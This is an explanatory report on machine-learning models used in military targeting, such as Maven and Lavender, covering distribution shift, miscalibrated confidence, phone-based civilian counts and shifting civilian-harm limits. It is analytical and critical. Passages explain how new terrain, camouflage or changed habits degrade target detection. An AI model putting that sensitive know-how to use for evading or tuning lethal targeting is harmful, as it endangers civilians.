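# Learned models of lethal judgment under changing norms, adversaries and battlefields

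## What does a model of lethal judgment learn, and what can change after training?

A learned model of lethal judgment is a machine-learning model that supplies all or part of a judgment about whether armed forces may attack a target. Developers train it on past targeting decisions or on people's labels for past cases. Militaries already use models for parts of this work. The largest known programme is Maven, the US military's AI effort for detecting objects and developing targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the programme's main software platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the platform had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

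Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision-support systems serve several phases of targeting, though the line can blur in practice. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision support into processing intelligence and nominating targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons. But it is in decision support that a model's output can stand in for an officer's opinion about who is a fighter or how many civilians are in a building.

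Every model of lethal judgment learns from a particular past period. Afterwards, commanders may tighten or loosen the rules on civilian harm, the enemy may change its habits, and the fighting may move to a different country. Each change can make the model wrong in a different way and in a different part of the decision.

### The parts of a targeting decision

The US military divides targeting by the order of the work (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and the Modern War Institute at West Point has matched AI methods to the phases of a similar Army scheme. For understanding what a model has learned, it helps more to divide the decision by the questions somebody has to answer:

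1. What is this object, or who is this person?
2. Is it a lawful target?
3. How much harm would the attack probably do to civilians and their property?
4. Is that harm excessive, given the military advantage?
5. What choice of weapon, timing or warning would reduce it?
6. Does a person with the authority to approve the attack approve it?

Only the first is a plain question of fact. The second falls under the duty of distinction, which allows a force to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, also lists civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting as lawful targets. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite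 military advantage. Including use matters for a learned model because a warehouse can become a military objective, and stop being one, while looking the same from above. The law presumes that people are civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2024) stresses in its analysis of Israel's digital targeting tools.

Questions three and four together make up proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No legal formula sets how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. Commanders judge proportionality on what they know before the strike, not on its results, as the Israeli army (IDF) points out in defence of its own practice. A model trained on the death tolls of past strikes would therefore learn something other than the legal test. The fifth question concerns precautions, the duty to take all feasible steps to spare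 civilians.

Approval for a strike depends on orders as well as law. Rules of engagement, which state when and how a force may attack, are often stricter than the law, and commanders can change them at short notice. One such rule sets the casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows how different the first two questions can be. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that on the night US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected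 his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software made no error in the task it was built for, which was detecting the vehicle. A human decided the separate question of whether it could lawfully be attacked.

### What a label records

Most of the models at issue are trained by supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct output, or label, for every input in the training data (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The input, x, is everything the model receives about a case, such as the pixels of an image or a person's phone records. The label, y, might be "tank", "fighter" or "strike approved". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible, on average, over all the past cases. With enough data and the usual ways of scoring the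 fit, the output approaches P(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. If officers approved 70 of 100 past strikes that looked alike in the data, the model's output for the next such strike will be about 0.7.

That 0.7 describes the officers' decisions, which depended on the rules they were under, the intelligence they had (including any that never entered the file) and the habits of their unit. x may include none of this. If the same rule was in force throughout the training period, the data don't show what officers would have approved under a different one, and more examples from the same period won't help. This produces a frozen standard, meaning that the model keeps applying the norm that was in force when people made the training decisions.

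Some labels depend more than others on the answers to the six questions. "Tank" depends on them little, since analysts working ten years apart would mostly agree on it. "Fighter" depends on a definition that armies and lawyers dispute. "Approved" depends on all six answers, so a change in any of them can make the label obsolete.

The standard test of a model does not detect changes that happen after its data were collected. Colijn and Podar describe the common practice of splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts come from the same war, months and orders. A high score is useful evidence that the model can reproduce decisions from that period, but it would be just as high if the rules had changed the day after data collection ended.

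### What fielded systems do

Maven began in 2017 as a way to handle more drone video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the present workflow. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery and mark them with a yellow box, and people review and validate the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike by time, distance and fuel, and a user selects one and orders the attack. Large language models, added later, let analysts question the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

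On paper, then, Maven's learned models cover the first question and its other software helps plan the strike, while people judge status and proportionality and give approval. It is less clear how much judgment those people exercise in each case. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

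The reported use of Lavender, an Israeli system, further illustrates what can change after training. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. By their account, the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. It did so after analysts manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. One officer said he spent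 about 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target was a man.

The army disputes nearly all of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one, and said that analysts must independently verify each target against the definitions in international law. The denial of any predictive tool is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said in public. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The claims about how officers used the scores after October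 2023 are less well supported because they depend on anonymous testimony.

The presentation also indicates how the labels came about. The technique was positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from a list of known positives (here, people the army already suspected of belonging to an armed group) and a large population about whom nothing is settled. The algorithm finds what distinguishes the listed people and then looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. Let s = 1 mean that a person is on the list, and y = 1 that the person really is a militant. If the list holds only militants, then

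P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) × P(y = 1 | x).

The algorithm can estimate the left-hand side from its data, but the army wants to know the last term. The two rank people in the same order if the middle term is constant, that is, if the known militants are a fair sample of all militants. There is reason to doubt this, because a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the 37,000 were junior. A score built on militants already known to intelligence partly measures how closely a person resembles that sort of militant. Whether the army corrected for this is not public.

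The list reportedly included people who were not militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source said that training on these people's communication patterns made the system more likely to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways. The 90 percent figure also needs care, because it measures agreement with analysts about affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser category than membership of an armed group. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have had no such affiliation. It probably did not hold, because officers said they lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short.

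Other tools inform other parts of the decision. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data appears to come from a system for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm across 620 blocks of Gaza, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a marked person enters a given place, often a family home, and so can influence when an attack happens. In the United States, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that detects civilians near a target and, once a user confirms the detections, passes them into checks on likely harm.

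Little is known about the AI capability that comes closest to judging the whole question. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon is reportedly using AI in Iran even to evaluate whether targeting is legal, and The Decoder, citing the Guardian, says Palantir's system uses "automated reasoning" about the legal grounds for a strike. Neither explains what the software takes in, or whether anyone trained it on past legal reviews. It may only search documents and draft text. So models reportedly contribute to most of the six questions, but separately, and no publicly known system has learned the complete judgment from a record of commanders' approvals, though some researchers would like to build one. The frozen-standard problem would be worst in such a system, but Lavender's loose definition of an operative suggests that a model covering a single question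 can have it too.

### What can change after training

The cases given to a model have a joint distribution, P(x, y), which is the product of P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x), how the right answer depends on the input. Distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between training and use. The two main kinds are a change in P(x) and a change in P(y | x).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to identify vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. The correct labels are the same in both places, but the model only approximates them, and does so well where it had many training examples. Its overall error rate is the sum, over all inputs, of P(x)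 times the chance of error at x. Moving to the desert puts most of the weight on inputs where the chance of error was always high but had seldom mattered because those inputs were rare. Varied training data does not fully protect against this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that developers who train on many landscapes but then test and tune only in temperate Europe may unintentionally fit the model to Europe. How much accuracy real systems lose this way would have to be measured.

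Concept drift is a change in P(y | x) itself, so the same input now has a different right answer. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army in earlier wars applied the designation "human target", meaning someone it might kill at home with civilians around, only to senior commanders. They say that after October 7, 2023 it extended the designation to every member of Hamas's military wing. A junior member could therefore become a target without any change in his file. A model trained on the older designations would have kept excluding him, however good its data. The army says its legal policy did not change during the war. That may be compatible with the sources' account, since an army can change whom it chooses to attack at home without changing its reading of the law. Either kind of change would make the model out of date.

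Colijn and Podar make nearly the same distinction in different terms. They use "data drift" for training data that no longer reflects the situation and "model drift" for a wider class that includes changed legal definitions and changed uniforms. But a change of uniform can alter either the model's inputs or their meaning. An army that adopts a camouflage pattern nobody has seen before presents the model with new inputs, while an army that starts wearing jackets that civilians also wear gives an old input a new meaning.

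P(y | x) can also change when the mix of people changes, even if the rules and everyone's conduct stay the same. For example, if a classifier flags 90 percent of fighters and 1 percent of civilians, then in a town where 2 percent of the people are fighters, about 65 percent of those it flags are fighters. In a town where only 0.5 percent are fighters, about 31 percent of those it flags are fighters and the rest are civilians, although the classifier flags each group at the same rate in both towns.

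War tends to produce several of these changes at once. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The features that might raise a person's score include changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In peacetime these may be informative. In October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of +972 Magazine's sources said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time. Moving house and switching phones became far more common, a change in P(x), and much weaker as evidence, a change in P(y | x). Outsiders cannot confirm that Lavender uses these features.

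An adversary can cause both kinds of shift on purpose. Covering a tank with netting in an unfamiliar pattern gives the model an input unlike its training images, though the right answer is still "tank". If fighters learn that switching phones attracts suspicion and stop doing it, the meaning of the habit changes, because the people who still switch phones will then mostly be civilians. Unlike terrain, opponents respond to the model, and they have a strong incentive to look for the changes that damage its performance most.

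### What "correct" means

Whether any of this makes a model incorrect depends on the standard, and people who discuss targeting systems use at least three. The first is agreement with past decisions, which a test on held-out data measures. The second is agreement with current orders, meaning that an officer who knew the facts and applied today's rules of engagement would reach the same answer. Testing this requires new cases that people have judged under the new rules. The third is whether the attack would be morally right, which people disagree about and no dataset settles. International law is relevant to all three, since it limits what orders may permit and supplies much of the vocabulary of moral criticism.

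The civil defence workers reportedly included in Lavender's training data show how a score can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. If they were labelled as operatives, a high score for another civil defence worker agrees with past decisions. But it conflicts with the army's stated directives, which require analysts to verify that each target meets the legal definition. The source who described the practice was also troubled by it, for reasons that no accuracy figure could address.

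The standards can also diverge in the other direction. If commanders relax strict limits on civilian deaths, a model trained on approvals made under those limits would advise against strikes that the new orders allow. An officer checking it against those orders would record this advice as errors, even though some people living near the targets would be alive because of it.

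## How much accuracy do targeting models lose on an unfamiliar battlefield?

A change of battlefield mainly affects two parts of a targeting decision: identifying objects and people, and estimating how many civilians are nearby. The best public evidence on identification concerns Maven. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 percent before they began to recover. These figures come from a reporter's interviews and describe models from 2022 or earlier. They are good evidence that new terrain can severely reduce a detector's accuracy, but weaker evidence of how accurate today's models would be.

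### Why a detector fails in new terrain

A detector divides an image into patches and scores each one for how likely it is to contain a target, for example a vehicle. Training raises the scores of patches that people labelled as vehicles and lowers the others. The model learns to use any pattern that helps with this, including ones unrelated to vehicles. If most vehicles in the training footage stand on dusty tracks, and most empty patches show scrub or rooftops, the scores will depend partly on dust.

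Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses only two cues, a boxy shape and a dusty background. One training patch in five contains a vehicle, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The shape appears in 80 percent of patches with a vehicle and 10 percent of patches without one. Dust appears in 90 percent and 10 percent. If the cues are otherwise unrelated, the shape multiplies the odds by 8 and the dust multiplies them by 9. A boxy shape on dust therefore gets odds of

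1/4 × 8 × 9 = 18 to 1,

or about 95 percent. Now the same vehicle drives into a jungle. In the training footage, a patch without dust was usually empty, so the model divides the odds by 9 where it used to multiply them:

1/4 × 8 × 1/9 ≈ 0.22 to 1,

or about 18 percent. But no patch in the jungle has dust, so its absence there carries no information. The shape alone would have given odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the software marks everything above 50 percent, the desert-trained model misses a vehicle that a model without the dust cue would have found.

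This counts as covariate shift because an analyst who saw the whole image would call the object a vehicle in either place. The cues the model extracts, however, no longer predict that answer in the same way. Testing on more desert footage would not expose the problem, because the dust cue does improve the score there. If no training image contained snow, training also did not constrain the scores for snow-covered shapes, which could take almost any value.

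### Maven in the Philippines and Ukraine

Maven's models were unreliable even before the military moved them to a different environment. In Somalia, where the programme first fielded them in 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions. But when the military used them in the Philippines, they "couldn't recognize anything".

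*Point, click, destroy* attributes the drop to the background, because people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. That fits the mechanism above, but Manson adds that the objects also differed. None of the accounts describes a test that separated the two causes, such as placing the same vehicles against both backgrounds, so the 40-point drop is the combined effect of everything that changed between the two countries.

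In Ukraine the models failed to recognise tanks, and they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. To learn that difference, a model needs pictures of wrecked tanks labelled as wrecks, not just more pictures of intact ones.

The US military moved satellites to collect new imagery and pressed its contractors to retrain the models. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for better algorithms overnight, and training them on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Scores started to rise again, but, as Manson told The Wire China, "that took time". It is unclear how much. Kraus writes that by May 2022, after resolving some early technical difficulties, the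 US unit was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, which suggests that accuracy recovered within about three months of the invasion. But the difficulties may have included more than accuracy, and a unit can pass on many targets from a poor detector if people check its output. By May, Russia had also already withdrawn from around Kyiv, where the retraining images came from.

Retraining probably restored only part of the lost accuracy. York (2024), in *NYT*, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks in various types of imagery 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. If the tests used models from after the retraining, snow still halved their accuracy. But the soldiers' figure is not broken down by weather. Snow hides tanks from people too, so without a human score for the same images,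 there is no way to tell how much of the drop was due to the model. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline.

Nor do these accounts define accuracy. For a detector, two measures matter:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all real targets present

A score of 30 percent could mean that 70 percent of the marked objects were something else (low precision), or that the model missed 70 percent of the vehicles (low recall). Low precision endangers civilians because the software marks their cars and trucks, while low recall mostly means the army misses targets. In Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after deployment. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections.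 If the area held 50 tanks and the model found all of them, fewer than 5 percent of its detections would be correct.

The figures for the Philippines and Ukraine all come from Manson's reporting, so the articles that repeat them do not confirm one another. Official statements since then have not supplied better figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The numbers officials give tend to measure output, which can rise whether or not accuracy improves. The agency's director said analysts had sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the software's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Another official at the agency told Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*,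 that the United States can now hit 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than a hundred before computer vision.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A drop in accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence dropped with it, because analysts could then set aside the weak detections. But confidence can be high even when a model is usually wrong, as an earlier US Air Force test showed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent.

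The reason lies in how a classifier computes confidence. It produces a raw score, z, for each category it has, and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, A and B,

confidence in A = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)).

If A's score leads B's by 2.2, the confidence in A is 90 percent. The formula uses only this lead and doesn't account for how different the image is from anything in the training data. An unfamiliar image can also produce a large lead if it contains cues that counted strongly in training. In the jungle example above, the patch held a vehicle, but the model gave that only an 18 percent chance, so it was 82 percent confident in the wrong answer.

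A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that outputs with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration is measured on a particular set of cases and may not hold on others. A model can be perfectly calibrated on oblique views of single missiles and badly calibrated on overhead views of several, and an operator couldn't tell the difference from the confidence score on the screen.

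Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That fairly explains the low accuracy, which suitable data would presumably have raised. It does less to resolve the problem with the model's confidence, because an officer in the field may not know that the training data were unsuitable and would naturally look to the confidence score for a warning.

### Would broader data or newer models solve this?

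Broader training data should help. If developers train a model on vehicles in deserts, jungles, towns and snow, no single background predicts the label, and the model has to rely on features that vehicles keep everywhere. But the images are hard to get. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 of them, each accurately labelled. According to the report on the Air Force test, militaries may have many images of one type, such as overhead views, and very few of any other. Photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are much harder to find than photographs of pedestrians. Developers can fill the gaps with synthetic images, but they have to generate them from the real images they have.

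Ship detection is the most recent test of what a large collection effort can achieve. The US military began gathering imagery of Chinese vessels on a large scale in 2023, and by summer 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But according to Bateman and Manson, the algorithms managed this only sometimes, and automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones meant to carry it. Part of the problem was fitting the software to many different drones, which has nothing to do with terrain. No accuracy percentage is public, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy itself is "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens can interrupt tracking.

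Officers may accept such errors at sea because they expect few civilians there. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a weapon that misses at sea hits water, rather than civilians as it would in a city. That reasoning covers weapons that miss, but a model that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship would send the weapon to the wrong vessel. In that case, the argument depends on civilian ships having had time to leave.

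A newer reply is that foundation models have made the problem much smaller. These are large models trained on vast, varied data and then adapted to particular tasks. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that they already let systems generalise across sensors, environments and missions with fewer hand-labelled images. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, knows the field well, but the paper supports this claim by citing an essay and a Pentagon strategy document, not a test. Pierson also warns that targeting models trained on static datasets "risk rapid obsolescence", since it is much harder to keep telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 than to recognise a tank.

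*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders on civilian tasks such as classifying land use and outlining buildings. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with no learning. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier or decoder on top, which they describe as the usual way to deploy such models. They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud and other atmospheric or sensor effects of increasing severity.

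Every encoder performed worse as image quality fell. On the classification tasks, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were no more stable than those trained on ordinary photographs, and they became more overconfident than the others. The measure was expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, the gap on clean images was about 2 percentage points for both groups. At the third level of cloud, it was 44 points for the satellite and aerial group and 25 for the other. In the Air Force test, the gap was 65 points. The satellite and aerial group's internal representations changed less as the images degraded, but they lost just as much of the information the task needed, so the smaller change was not a sign of robustness.

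The usual fixes did little. Neither temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen on familiar data, nor averaging several models made up for the damage. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Letting the models decline to answer when their confidence was low also failed. Under the heaviest cloud, they classified only 15 percent of images correctly, but their confidence stayed so high that almost every image passed the cutoff.

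Heavy cloud hides the ground, which explains the low accuracy but does not justify the high confidence. A more serious limitation is that Lehmann and colleagues studied only what they call near shift, meaning the same scenes seen under worse conditions. They did not test models on another continent or on detecting military vehicles. Today's encoders may be much better than the models Maven took to the Philippines, and the comparison does not rule this out.

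Even after pretraining on varied images, developers must adapt the model using labelled examples of actual targets. If most of those examples come from one theatre, the model can again learn to associate targets with that theatre's backgrounds. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the ranking of encoders on clean images also became a poor predictor of their ranking on degraded ones. An army that buys the detector with the best score at home may therefore not be getting the best one for its next war.

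### Counting civilians by their phones

Estimates of civilian harm depend on local conditions as much as object detection does. According to Country News's report on a New York Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, the Israeli military in Gaza often used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. The model relied mainly on estimates of mobile-phone use rather than extensive surveillance of the targeted building. The military told the newspaper that its methods had consistently followed the law.

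The report does not give the formula. The simplest estimate of this kind would be

people in the building now ≈ usual residents × (phones active in the area now ÷ phones active before).

This works if people leave all the buildings in an area at about the same rate, and if those who stay keep using their phones as before. The first assumption is doubtful because the war displaced most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and damage to the phone network or a lack of electricity would undermine the second.

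In a hypothetical example, a block has ten buildings with ten residents each and 60 active phones. Half the residents leave, and the number of active phones falls to 30. The formula gives five people per building, which is correct on average. But if the 50 people who stayed have gathered in two of the buildings, 25 in each, the estimate for each of those two is a fifth of the true number. If half of the remaining phones then lose power or signal, the estimate falls to 2.5 people per building, while each of the two still holds 25.

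The formula can also overestimate occupancy. If displaced families crowd into a district and bring their phones, it will assign occupants to empty buildings. The size of the error in the real estimates is unknown, because measuring it would require a count of who was in each building. The number of usual residents may also have been wrong from the start if it came from an old census.

Strictly, this is concept drift and not covariate shift, because the same number of active phones now corresponds to a different number of people. The Israeli estimate may have been simple arithmetic without machine learning, but a model trained on phone records from before the war would have the same flaw, however many records it had. Watching the building for long enough before a strike could reveal the error. Otherwise, the error affects the decision about who may approve the attack. According to the investigation,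 mid-ranking officers could at the start of the war order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In the invented block, the phone estimate would have placed a crowded building well within that limit even though the true count exceeded it.

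## What happens to a trained model when civilian-harm rules change?

The Israeli army's limit of 20 civilians in Gaza was new in October 2023, and the army partly tightened it in November. American limits have also changed often. The figures below come from Defense Daily, Military Times and *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), the New York Times investigation that revealed the Israeli order. Most of the American figures are casualty cutoff values, which require higher approval for a strike but do not forbid it.

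| When and where | Reported limit on expected civilian deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, Iraq | 30 | Defense Daily |
| From 2007, Iraq | As high as 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| 2010, Afghanistan | 9 | Military Times |
| Much of the Obama administration | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| 2016, parts of Iraq and Syria | Up to 10 | Military Times |
| 2018, US doctrine | No cutoff value | Defense Daily |
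| Gaza before October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Gaza from October 7, 2023 | 20 | Kingsley |
| Gaza from November 2023 | Half the previous number for some low-ranking militants | Kingsley |

A model that learned its limit from one row of this table would apply the wrong limit in most of the others. The table leaves out changes in who counts as a target and in how sure an officer has to be. These changes are harder to put in a table and harder to correct in a model.

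### American limits since 2001

Numerical limits on civilian harm began after the US missed a chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On October 7, 2001, an armed Predator drone located him in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the Predator operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people were standing near Omar. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Commanders who faced the same objection could then cite a figure that senior leaders had already accepted.

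In May 2013 President Obama announced a different sort of rule, which barred strikes on terrorists without "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014) reported that drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became much rarer afterwards. But when the United States began bombing the Islamic State in 2014, the White House said the rule did not cover Iraq and Syria, because it applied only outside "areas of active hostilities".

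So the same government was using two standards at once, depending on the country. An image of a building does not show which legal category its location falls into. Suppose a training set pools cases from two campaigns, one that forbids any expected civilian deaths and one that allows up to 10, without recording which campaign each case came from. If it holds equal numbers of four-death proposals from each, the model will give the next such strike a 0.5 probability of approval. Neither commander would give that answer, because the standard frozen into the model is an average of the two rules and was never issued by anyone.

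The rules for Iraq and Syria then loosened, though accounts differ on when. Military Times reported in 2016 that since the previous autumn the Pentagon had given the commander of the war more authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians, and that several areas now had a limit of 10. Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016. Both may be partly right, if the limit stayed at zero for most targets but was higher in a few areas. According to Military Times, a permission might cover a single city block and last a few hours. The military's orders presumably record the dates, but a developer would need the orders for each block and hour to match each past decision to the rule behind it.

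Even then, the approvals might not reveal the cutoff. Gersten, who later became a deputy commander in the war on the Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If that was typical, strikes above and below the cutoff were both labeled "approved", and the cutoff affected only who approved them and how long it took. A model trained on those labels would learn a looser standard than the written one.

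In 2018 the Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had found them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, military adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, agreed they had served little purpose, because the military did not check expected deaths against actual ones. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought a number at least made commanders consider the people on the ground. Removing the number instead of replacing it leaves no new figure to compare a trained model's outputs with, so the only way to find the model's errors is to have commanders judge a fresh set of cases.

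The Pentagon also revised its legal guidance, the Law of War Manual, twice in 2016. Savage reports in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that the second revision dealt with when forces may fire on a military target with civilians nearby, such as human shields or workers in a weapons factory. In July 2023 the department changed the manual again, telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In the earlier text, the department had denied that customary law contained such a presumption.

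Finkelstein and Kittrie (2025), in *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, trace the US Defense Department's programme for reducing civilian harm to a review of casualties that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered in 2017. The department issued the action plan, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, in August 2022 and a formal instruction in 2023. The programme placed staff in the regional commands, where some of them acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. If these arguments changed commanders' minds, the same proposal was less likely to be approved after 2022 than before, but no number in any order would show the change because the programme did not set a new casualty limit.

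The second Trump administration reversed direction in early 2025. Air Force Times (2025) reported that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the targets were already officially designated as terrorists. CBS News reported that the threshold for strikes had been lowered and the range of targets widened, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared the story with the comment "Correct". Later that year Hegseth told generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the civilian-harm programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen by the start of the war with Iran. Central Command, which had asked to keep its 16 staff, was left with one.

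The written policy changed much less. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told Congress that it maintained its policies on civilian harm throughout fiscal 2025. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found progress on the 2022 plan up to February 2025 but also found that parts of the department had not fully implemented it. These statements are compatible with ProPublica's account, since a policy can remain in force with hardly anyone to carry it out. A developer who checked a model only against the written policy would conclude that nothing had changed.

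The policy may be about to change again. In April 2026 the department's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders whom Hegseth had overruled endorsed the idea. ProPublica reported in August that the programme could soon be partly revived, but did not report a decision.

### Israeli limits before and after October 7

Israeli rules changed more, and faster. Under the protocols Kingsley describes, Level Zero forbids putting any civilian at risk, and Levels One, Two and Three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the high command made Level Three the standard. Mid-ranking officers could use it against the lowest-ranking fighters as well as senior ones.

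At 10:50 p.m. the next day, a second order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Two days later, the high command removed that cap. From November, it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, presumably from 20 to 10. The rules remained far looser than before the war.

A model that judges one strike at a time cannot learn a rule like the daily cap. While the cap was in force, the right answer for a given building depended on how many civilians other strikes had already put at risk that day, so two identical files could have opposite answers if one was judged in the morning and the other that night.

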